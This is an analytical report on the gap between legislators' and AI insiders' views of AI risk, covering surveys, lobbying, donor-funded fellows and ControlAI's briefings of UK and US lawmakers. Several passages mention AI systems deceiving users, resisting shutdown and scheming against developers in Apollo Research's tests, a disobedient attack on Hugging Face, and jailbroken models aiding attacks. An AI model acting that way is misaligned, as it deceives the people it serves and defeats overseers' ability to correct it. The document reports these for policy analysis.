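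Some executives fit the common assumption that insiders worry about extinction while legislators worry about present harms, but the wider field does not. Far more published researchers had serious concerns about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals. When state offices chose subjects for legislation from a list that didn't include extinction, privacy came first, followed by a requirement that companies assess the risks of certain AI products, at 45%.

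Legislators and insiders agree most clearly that companies shouldn't police themselves. About seven Republican state offices and no Democratic ones favored self-regulation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that about 15% of the researchers and 26% of the voters they surveyed would have tech companies manage the risks. The voters feared AI more than the researchers did, but they also trusted national governments less, which may explain why more of them would rely on companies.

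Views differ, however, on who should regulate AI. More than half of both the researchers and the voters chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. The professors in the Axios survey favoured a federal "Department of AI" or a global regulator over Congress, the White House or the private sector. Republican state offices, however, gave international bodies significantly less weight than Democratic ones, and were about 31 percentage points less supportive of expanding the government's AI expertise. Specialists therefore tend to prefer the kinds of regulator that many Republican legislators trust least. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, said that nobody trusts either the government or companies to regulate AI.

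Insiders' opinions on the cost of regulation range from Andreessen's to Amodei's, but no survey has measured how many insiders hold each view. The party difference among state offices is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce one that large about 9% of the time.

In Illinois, even a small burden on businesses caused some division between the parties. In 2019, legislators from both parties passed a bill requiring employters to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provision, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". But some legislators thought it an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a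 small group of Republicans voted against it.

On China, Amodei thinks companies in democracies should coordinate first and governments should seek agreement with authoritarian states later. Here too, nobody has counted how many of his colleagues think this is realistic, so it is unclear whether legislators who talk about a race with China disagree with insiders.

### Does experience with chatbots explain the gap?

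One explanation for the gap on loss of control is that most legislators know AI as a chatbot that summarises documents, while laboratory staff watch agents work for hours and sometimes misbehave. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, six in ten used AI at least once a day. Their most common uses were background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). These uses fit that explanation, but they don't show that using AI this way makes anyone complacent.

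Among Republicans, 69% used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, and Democrats were more than twice as likely to avoid it entirely. If more use led to more concern, Republicans should be keener to regulate AI, but they aren't. This isn't a fair test, since the parties also disagree about regulation for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing light and heavy users within each party would be better.

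The type of experience legislators have with AI may affect their views more than the amount. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of how "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards someone had bypassed, could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, Republican August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and said that guardrails were needed, and fellow Republican Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". Both men were probably already familiar with ordinary chatbots. But they were reacting to misuse, not loss of control, and they spoke just after the demonstration, so their remarks don't show whether the alarm lasted.

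Technical training doesn't reliably make people worry about AI either. The Georgia Tech students knew far more about AI than the average American and were much more supportive of its use. Seeing a system fail may worry people more than understanding how it works.

### Constituents and money

Constituents' opinions can't easily explain why legislators would be less worried than insiders. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute campaigns for strict rules, and respondents may not have thought about what they would lose if development slowed. But *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes people in the United States and Britain as more concerned than optimistic overall. If legislators simply followed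 such polls, they would probably have passed tougher laws by now.

A voter can support strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate because of taxes or healthcare. Constituents probably have more influence over which harms legislators mention. In 2023, for example, Marsha Blackburn asked about Nashville's musicians.

Financial incentives might affect insiders' beliefs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is convenient. The students were more likely than the public to think society benefits from automating labour (by 0.76 points) and from self-driving cars (by 1.29 points), both of which offer large commercial opportunities. But they were slightly less positive than the public about recommendation systems, which are also very profitable.

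O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed. The students were also younger, richer, more often male, and less sceptical of technology in general than the public, which could explain their optimism. The comparison was a weak test of insiders' motives anyway, because most of the students didn't work in AI, let alone own shares in an AI laboratory.

The study also found that members of the public who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more supportive of its use, but that this expectation had much less effect on whether they wanted regulation. If insiders are similar, having a financial stake in AI might make them optimistic about the technology without making them oppose rules. That would help explain why so many well-paid AI lab employees signed a letter asking for tools to slow their own industry.

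Legislators have incentives too, which mostly favour light regulation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes how the AI industry's political campaign in 2025 copied the cryptocurrency industry's tactics and hired some of the same people. A legislator who worries about AI may reasonably fear becoming a target. That fear could make legislators sound less concerned than they are, so it explains their public statements better than their beliefs.

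### Party

As the survey of local officials suggested, party matters more for which remedies people favour than for which risks they fear. Jacobson and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in people's answers, on 12 questions that 91 respondents had answered in full. The main dimension, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from favouring innovation to favouring ethics, regulation and careful management. Party had little to do with where an office fell on this dimension and was prominent only in the next one, which accounted for 21%.

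This result is compatible with the wide party gap on formal regulation, because some Republican offices were as worried as any Democratic ones but still preferred light oversight. The dimensions are only approximate, since there were 91 respondents, and they describe opinion before AI became an election issue. Jacobson and colleagues expect the opportunity for bipartisan agreement to shrink as lobbying becomes better organised.

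Party can't explain the gap between legislators and insiders by itself, because insiders disagree just as sharply without being divided along party lines.

### Whom policymakers hear from

Legislators may also differ from worried insiders because they mostly hear from other people. The largest count of such contacts covers British ministers. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compiled official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held 314 of them, about five a week. In that department's meetings on AI, they found 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

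These figures don't quite match, because a ratio of 8.7 to one and 28 non-industry voices would imply about 244 industry voices, not 314. The compilers may have counted differently for different figures, but the imbalance is large either way.

The compilers have an interest in this finding. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI had a chance to comment on a draft, and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. The compilers disclose all this and point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence. Their count leaves out special advisers, informal contacts and the companies' own government-affairs staff.

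The main limit of this count for comparing legislators with insiders is that it covers only ministers' meetings. British ministers sit in Parliament, but they hold these meetings as members of the government. Backbench MPs don't have to disclose theirs, so no similar count exists for them, and it is unclear whether they hear from as many companies as ministers do.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee, separately from the jailbreaking demonstration. Axios reports that the briefings dealt with new models with advanced cyber capabilities and the implications for critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it had held several other briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly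 briefed congressional staff.

More contact with companies doesn't necessarily make legislators calmer. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of what the model could do, which is not reassuring. But the companies chose what to tell the staffers about their own products, and the briefings were classified, so outsiders can't check what they left out. The topics that became public, cyberattacks and China, are also ones that Congress already knew how to think about.

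Two Colorado bills suggest that who testifies can matter. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on discriminatory pricing or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. That bill won more Republican support.

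The bills covered different subjects, and the second regulated public bodies more than businesses, so academics may not have been the deciding factor. Industry also does not always oppose regulation. In Idaho, pretrial software threatened the business of companies that insure bail, and a trade group for those companies was central to drafting the 2019 law on the software.

### Did donors bring the fear to Washington?

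All these explanations address why legislators don't share the fears of worried insiders. Politico's 2023 reporting suggested something close to the reverse, that people with technology money had brought the fear of extinction to Washington while many legislators cared more about present harms.

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the grant-maker's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon argued that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda. He wrote that this might crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story for Fortune, went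 further and said the organisation was "covertly" wielding influence.

A later Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, linked the funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the greatest threats. It reported that staffers with this funding worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had chosen to lead on AI.

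Several legislators said other harms deserved more attention. Ted Lieu asked why so few of the groups that lobbied him wanted to regulate bias in facial recognition. Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about "those existential things" but stressed that AI was already sorting job applications. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Booker and Foushee are Black, and the researcher Safiya Noble told Politico she was not surprised that Black members led on near-term harms, because Black communities suffer most of them. Her account fits the explanation that legislators' views reflect their constituents' priorities.

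Other legislators sounded more frightened. At a hearing in September 2023, Mitt Romney said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, and Maggie Hassan said she also focused more on the downsides. The witnesses included researchers from two organisations with Open Philanthropy funding. These witnesses may have alarmed the senators, or the senators may already have been alarmed and wanted to hear from them.

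Open Philanthropy disputed the criticism. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account of Bordelon's article, spokesman Mike Levine said Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon, which ran the fellowship. He said Horizon had begun the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until it could pay the fellows itself. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, argued that evidence about catastrophes is always limited because they haven't happened yet. He pointed out that people had called the group's work on pandemics speculative before COVID. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, said Congress could address near-term and existential risks together. He added that campaigners on bias also had billions of dollars behind them.

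Levine addresses who managed the fellows but not the complaint that one donor's priorities had spread through Congress. Berger gives a good answer to the charge that the fear was baseless but doesn't rebut the claim that money had amplified it.

The financial links are the best-supported part of Politico's case, and the suggestion that the fear served AI companies is weaker. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few firms able to comply. That is a reasonable objection to licensing, but it doesn't show that the donors wanted to entrench those firms. Hammond noted that the donors had started building their policy network nearly ten years earlier, when few people in Washington were thinking about AI.

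The fellows' effect on legislators' beliefs is the hardest to show. An office that takes an AI fellow was probably interested in AI already. In 2023 legislators could also get the same warning from ChatGPT's makers, Senate testimony and the statement on extinction. Mike Rounds had two AI staffers funded by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. He told reporters that the thought of a biological war using AI kept him up at night, but he refused to significantly slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. His staff may have influenced his fears, but evidently not enough to make him support a slowdown.

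The feature also quotes people who thought the campaign was struggling. The economist Robin Hanson had heard that its members were "having trouble getting through". An anonymous researcher said frightening claims could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but the policymaker would forget them without something practical to do.

A better test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that applied for one but didn't get one, using statements and votes from before and after. It would also need a record of what legislators feared beforehand. The surveys from 2021 to 2023 can't provide that, because they included no question about extinction. Politico may be right that legislators had other priorities, but those surveys don't prove it.

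Companies that opposed strict rules soon organised as well. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. It contrasts Congressman Lieu's scepticism about new rules with his statement a year earlier that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. The lobbying may have contributed to this change, but it probably didn't start it. In November 2023, when the campaign was only beginning to form, Lieu told Politico he wasn't sure AI posed extreme threats.

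## What happens when a legislator is briefed on AI risk

Campaigners who share Hubinger's fears now request hundreds of meetings with legislators, including those who otherwise hear mostly from industry. The fullest description of these meetings comes from García Martínez, who briefed over 70 UK parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staffers alone. Her later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first briefings up to February 2026. She wanted support from everyone she met, so her posts are better evidence of what people said than of how well the briefings worked.

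### Getting the meeting

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez emailed parliamentarians to offer a 45-minute briefing, and wrote again if they didn't answer. She reasons that a busy office deals with whatever is at the top of its inbox, so one or two unanswered emails are weak evidence that it isn't interested. Nobody got angry with her, and some people thanked her for persisting. Before each meeting she looked up the person's role and searched Hansard, the official record of debates, for anything they had said about AI. At the end of the meeting she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested too.

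Her repeated emails probably reduced selection bias by bringing in people who would otherwise have ignored her, but introductions probably increased it, because supporters tend to suggest colleagues likely to be sympathetic. Once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, introductions became more common and meetings easier to get, so her later audiences may have been friendlier than her early ones.

She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of their experience came from occasionally using a chatbot, for example to help write a speech. Staffers knew slightly more, but few had followed the wider debate, and many said they lacked the time. She didn't test anyone's knowledge, so this is only an impression, but it fits Appraise's 2023 survey, in which few MPs felt they understood AI's implications.

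Several MPs and staffers told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They also liked being able to ask "silly questions". Some American legislators' offices seem to need the same chance. García Martínez quotes a US advocate who, in February 2025, met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and see how it works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data centre is.

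### From the list of names to the request

Two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez starts with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. If she opened by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would immediately ask how, and she would have to prove it without any scientific standing of her own. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. Some people scan the page and remark that Bill Gates is on it. If listeners look uncomfortable, she says she felt the same way and wondered what was driving the concern, before beginning her explanation.

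Citing the list is an argument from authority, which is reasonable when the listener has 45 minutes and no technical training. Legislators also rely on experts about vaccines and bridges. But a parliamentarian who saw only the list would not learn that LeCun, who is about as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, thinks they are wrong.

García Martínez next explains how developers make AI, which she sums up as "grown, not built". Engineers write traditional software line by line and broadly understand what each part does. A neural network instead learns patterns from large amounts of data, and looking inside it reveals little about how it works. In her replies to comments on the first post, she says she spends time on this because some listeners assume that if an AI system behaves in a certain way, an engineer must have programmed it to. Loss of control then sounds absurd to them, since the engineer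 could just delete the offending line. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that some AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down even though nobody programmed them to.

The explanation is accurate, although "grown" may understate how much developers influence the result through the data they choose and the behaviour they reward. It shows that an AI system can behave in ways nobody intended. The argument that AI could cause extinction requires several more steps, and those are the steps critics like LeCun dispute.

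Her main argument for regulation is a comparison with other industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can hold several times its maximum expected load, drug companies must run trials before selling a medicine, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She argues that if AI is a high-risk technology, its developers should have to meet strict standards too.

A sceptic can reply that those rules followed real collapses, poisonings and crashes, whereas AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Another difficulty is that engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system would be safe. A rule requiring proof would therefore amount to a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI openly wants. A legislator who agrees that AI should meet the standards of aviation may not realise that this could mean supporting such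 a ban.

García Martínez supports her points with examples, polls and press articles. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, 87% of the British public supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. When she takes out the articles, parliamentarians usually ask to keep them. She keeps the explanation simple because anyone who supports the campaign will have to defend it to colleagues and constituents in their own words.

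The meeting ends with a request to sign a short statement. It repeats the experts' warning about extinction, praises specialised AI in fields such as medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs warned at first that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

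ControlAI's own proposals are much more specific. In the comments, García Martínez describes a regulator that would license any training run that uses more than 10^25 calculations, make large cloud providers check who their customers are, and prohibit superintelligence. She discusses policy in more depth with legislators who stay involved.

One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through and asked, "what can I do about it?", adding that they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". A single backbencher can't do much about superintelligence, and García Martínez now mentions practical next steps earlier in the conversation. The anonymous researcher in Politico's feature had made much the same point.

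### Objections and answers

Many people García Martínez met found it hard to believe that the chatbots they had tried could ever be dangerous. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez responds to such doubts with examples of worrying behaviour. Her favourite is a two-minute video about a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave models a goal and put them in situations where scheming against their developers would help achieve it, and several of the models schemed.

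This only partly answers the staffer, because the study shows that models could scheme in tests designed to allow it, while she doubted that AI could do anything important. Evidence of capability would be more relevant, and there is far more of it now than when she wrote in May 2025. An advocate today could describe the attack on Hugging Face, which involved both capability and disobedience.

Live demonstrations may work even better. House members who watched some in April 2026 called for urgent action afterward. In May, Anthropic executives showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how Mythos finds weaknesses in software and reasons about them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A demonstration like this directly answers the complaint about recipes, but it doesn't show whether people could lose control of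 the model.

When people suspect the executives of hype, García Martínez points to scientists who give the same warning and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. The employees are the stronger evidence, as Kokotajlo's case suggests. Her answer is slightly at odds with her opening, though, because she shows people the chief executives' names to impress them, then has to rely on other people's names when a listener distrusts the executives.

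Others are defeatist. One argument is that if governments can't even get videos of suicides off the internet, they couldn't manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez says "exactly", and argues that the time to act is now because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That's a good reply to someone who wants to wait, but not to someone who thinks governments would fail however early they started.

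A better reply is that advanced AI is easier to police than online video. Billions of people can upload a video, but only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need huge numbers of specialised chips from a supply chain with few suppliers. Policing may get harder if training becomes cheaper, which is a more specific reason to act early.

When people trust a company's board to stop a dangerous project, García Martínez asks them, "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?" Most people quickly admit that boards don't. But the question is too easy, since a person can admit this and still expect a board to step in before its company destroys the world.

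Explaining why a board might fail in this case would be more convincing. Directors answer to the company and its investors, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. They might also think stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would carry on, a problem AI employees described in their July letter. Even if a board does act, its decision may not last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, though they did not give safety as their reason, and he was back within days.

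Some objections rest on the common misunderstanding that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. García Martínez replies that it only needs to recognize that doing what its developer intended is not the best way to achieve its goals. This is a good answer, and close to Russell's point about the robot that fetches coffee.

China also comes up, although she left it out of her first post. When a commenter asked about it, she wrote that racing to develop a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. Her reply leaves open what Britain or the United States should do if China keeps going.

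A staffer once asked Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI's work in the United States, whether he was one of the "idiots who want China to win". Leahy agreed that it would be dumb for the United States to pause alone and said that it should negotiate an international deal, as it did with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Leahy says the staffer seemed interested. His reply rebuts the suggestion that campaigners want only the United States to pause. Whether anyone could verify such a deal is a technical question that no staffer could settle in a short meeting.

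### Briefings in Washington

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers while working at the Center for AI Safety. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), a written conversation with LessWrong user hath. Before the meetings, he consulted ten to twenty people who worked on AI policy, most of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One prominent figure told him not to go.

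Wasil learned that a typical congressional office ranks its staff from the chief of staff down through the legislative director, legislative assistants and legislative correspondents to interns and fellows. The order can vary, because members run their offices as they like and may trust an intern who knows a subject well. He mostly met assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors.

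Wasil got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. His timing was good, since Altman had just testified to the Senate, and the statement on extinction, which Wasil had helped draft, came out while he was in Washington. He would introduce himself, say that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outline some ideas for regulation and then take questions. Staffers asked about extinction, but also about deepfakes and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China.

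Wasil had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most had no firm opinion, and some said they were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Many staffers were glad that someone else was thinking about the problem but did not expect their own member to work on it. Only about 10% of offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a major part in someone else's.

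He counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were also in a position to help with legislation. That is 6–8% of his meetings. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

His account has an important limitation, because he rarely emphasised loss of control or superintelligence. He mentioned them in a longer list of dangers and says he would give them more prominence if he did it again. The staffers may therefore have been responding to the general idea that AI is dangerous, and might have been less receptive to the argument García Martínez puts at the centre of her briefings.

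Wasil would also bring a draft bill, because many staffers asked for one and seemed to take visitors who had one more seriously. He would replace his paper of more than 20 pages with a one-page summary and bring business cards.

The Center for AI Policy, a separate group that Wasil helped to start, held meetings like these regularly. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that it had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, while employing an average of about six full-time staff. It aimed to meet with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy for half an hour every quarter. It also wrote a model bill that would make companies pay for independent audits of their most advanced systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate.

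Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could be catastrophic, or had never heard a calm, simple explanation of why. One of their most common questions was what some other group thought of his proposals. Offices prefer to support bills that might pass, so they want to know who supports and opposes a bill before spending much time on its merits.

Half an hour a quarter isn't much for a subject this complicated. Staffers who want more can take a course, such as the three-day event in August 2026 described in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

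Ordinary citizens also brief legislators. PauseAI wrote its *US Lobbying Guide* for people with almost no experience of advocacy. At PauseCon, a 2026 conference in Washington, the largely separate non-profit PauseAI US trained volunteers to lobby and arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty people. The volunteers asked members of Congress to support a global treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a fallback, they asked for support for a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal on evaluating AI risk.

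Constituents led the meetings where possible, and some volunteers worked in pairs, with one explaining the technology and the other the policy. One group had an appointment with Representative Veronica Escobar, but a vote delayed her and she only had time to say hello, so her staff took the meeting. Staffers asked sensible questions, including how soon the volunteers expected dangerous AI. One volunteer still found it hard to judge how the meetings had gone, because being friendly to visitors is part of a staffer's job.

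### Members and staffers

Advocates in both countries describe audiences who knew little about AI, were happy to ask basic questions and wanted something specific to do. They agree that a single meeting achieves little without follow-up. García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's background, such as a computer science degree or previous work on regulation, affected a meeting more than party did. Wasil couldn't identify any trait that predicted which staffers would be sympathetic, but with only four allies he had little chance of spotting a pattern.

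The briefings differ most in who attends them. Of García Martínez's 140 first briefings, 126 (90%) were with a parliamentarian. Wasil met two members of Congress during his trip, both through staffers. Even ControlAI mostly meets staff in Washington. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports that by May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, so it met a member in at most about one office in five.

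A British MP can agree to sign a statement before the meeting ends, but a congressional staffer usually has to persuade a superior, who then has to persuade the member. The argument may get weaker each time someone repeats it. But García Martínez finds staffers more candid than parliamentarians about what they don't understand, so she tests new arguments on them.

The requests differ because the two legislatures work differently. In Britain the government controls most of the legislative timetable, so a backbencher contributes mainly by speaking, questioning ministers, proposing amendments and adding to public pressure. A campaign statement suits that role. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which helps explain why American staffers kept asking for a draft.

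### Politeness and power

In a reply to Wasil, a commenter who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 took a much bleaker view of Wasil's meetings. He argued that about 20% of members hold more than 80% of the power in Congress, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to meet. He wrote that their staff talk to as many visitors as possible and make them feel heard, partly to hide how little influence the office has, and that many offices hire people who are good at pretending to listen. In his view, the real negotiation takes place around committee chairs, and lobbyists close to them write much of the legislative text.

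He gave no evidence for the 80% number, which is probably a figure of speech. But if he is even roughly right, counting meetings could be very misleading. If a legislature had 20 powerful members and 80 weak ones, and 10% of the powerful members and 50% of the weak ones agreed to a briefing, a campaigner would hold 42 meetings, only two of them with powerful members.

Wasil agreed that committees matter a great deal. A new bill goes to one or more committees. Each committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether the committee discusses it. If a majority of the committee votes for the bill, party leaders decide whether the whole chamber considers it. If several committees receive the same bill, any one of them can stop it. Winning over ten junior members in a briefing may therefore achieve less than winning over one chair.

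The New Jersey and Texas members whose offices one PauseCon volunteer visited were all Democrats, so they had little say over the Republican-controlled committees. Contacts like these become more useful if Democrats win a majority.

Green-Lowe accepts part of the criticism. He writes that even the most unwelcome group can get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because humouring visitors is easier than offending them. But he says his own group routinely met legislative directors and committee lawyers, who also contacted it for advice. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed.

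This is the right kind of evidence, because asking for advice and changing a bill both require more than politeness. But outsiders can't check much of it. Green-Lowe doesn't name the three offices, because that would break Washington's norms. He was also writing to raise money for a group that he said would otherwise have to close. Some of his evidence is public, though. Three offices quoted the group in press releases about bills it had endorsed.

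The criticism about power applies to Britain too, since ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, while AI companies met ministers. García Martínez has also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but she doesn't say what came of it. In the United States, AI companies speak directly to powerful people. Axios reports that Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has hosted private roundtables with technology and AI executives. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI urged members of Congress to "act now" in messages to some of their offices, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

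Another worry is that legislators may be too easy to persuade. A commenter on García Martínez's first post argued that if fear can move officials this quickly, lobbyists who offer positive incentives should be able to move them further. Someone else replied that this would require parliamentarians to be like ducklings, impressed by whoever reached them first. The first commenter has a point, because a legislator who had never heard the argument for extinction risk probably hadn't heard the best replies to it either, and García Martínez asks for a public commitment at the same meeting. But the second does too, because parliamentarians hear from lobbyists constantly, and many of those she met did not sign.

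Briefings can also lead legislators to conclusions that campaigners don't want. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a post about ControlAI's plans, warned that raising awareness of AI risk had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that raising it among governments could easily backfire too. A legislator who comes to believe that superintelligence is possible may decide that their own country must build it first. Westerman and Crawford already talk about AI in roughly those terms. At least one advocate who briefs congressional staffers now avoids talking about arms races because he found that it sometimes made them keener to outcompete China.

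## How far briefings change legislators' positions

ControlAI judges its briefings mainly by whether legislators later sign its campaign statement. It publishes the signatories' names, so outsiders can check this part of its results, which is unusual in lobbying. It also publishes a conversion rate, which is the share of briefed legislators who then sign, excluding those who were already supporters.

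### ControlAI's count

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed 70-odd UK parliamentarians, and one in three of them supported the campaign. The number of lawmakers supporting it passed 100 that December (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*) and had reached 125 by 5 May 2026 (lgonza). Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

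| Date | Briefed | Supporters | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 70 UK parliamentarians | none given | one in three |
| December 2025 | none given | over 100 (UK) | none given |
| January 2026 | over 200 parliamentarians, all countries | over 110 (UK) | about one in two (UK) |
| March 2026 | 279 legislators, all countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | none given | none given |
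| 5 May 2026 | over 160 meetings (UK) | 125 (UK) | 48.5% (UK) |
| August 2026 | over 400 legislators in four countries | over 125 (UK), over 30 (Canada) | none given |

Every number in the table originated with ControlAI. The January and March figures come from a summary that ControlAI (2026) posted on LessWrong, and the August figures come from its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, so she was reporting her own results. lgonza took the May 2026 figures from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff. lgonza and a co-author aren't independent either, since they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI.

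No independent party has audited the meetings. The signatures are easier to trust, because a legislator who found their name listed by mistake would probably complain. One version of the list, on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has about 120 names and includes the MP Kim Johnson twice, but the duplicate hardly changes the total.

The UK figure barely changed between May and August, even though the Hugging Face attack became public in July. This may mean ControlAI had already signed up most of the people who were easy to persuade. But the home page gives only a rounded figure, and Parliament doesn't sit for most of August. Scotland and Wales also elected new parliaments two days after lgonza's count, so some of the 32 devolved signatories may have left office.

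In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 legislators in roughly nine months. The group launched its Canadian campaign with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. But one version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada has only 13 entries, including one from Martin Champoux on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. The Bloc has just over 20 MPs, so counting each of them would bring the total past 30. If ControlAI counted this way, most of its Canadian supporters are on the list because of a party's decision, and the list doesn't show how many of them attended a briefing or would have signed on their own.

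The campaigns in Germany and the United States have produced fewer public results. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and called on Canada, not Germany, to negotiate a ban, apparently because someone had copied the Canadian text. For the United States, ControlAI reports over 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 but does not give the number of supporters, so readers cannot calculate a conversion rate.

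### What the signatories agreed to

The UK statement opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. This is true, so a legislator who thought those people were badly mistaken could still honestly endorse that sentence.

The statement then praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. This warning is the only claim about danger that signatories make in their own voice. It doesn't mention extinction or say how likely superintelligence is or when it might arrive. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 could agree with it. So could someone whose main fear is that China will build superintelligence first, since that would also threaten British security.

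Finally, an MP can sign without a firm opinion about loss of control. Signatories ask the UK to keep the promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems that Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to keep its party's promise, and an opposition MP may want to point out that it hasn't.

García Martínez accurately describes the signatories as having "acknowledged the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk. lgonza goes further and describes the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk". The statement's wording doesn't quite support that, because a signatory can recognise that experts are worried without agreeing with them.

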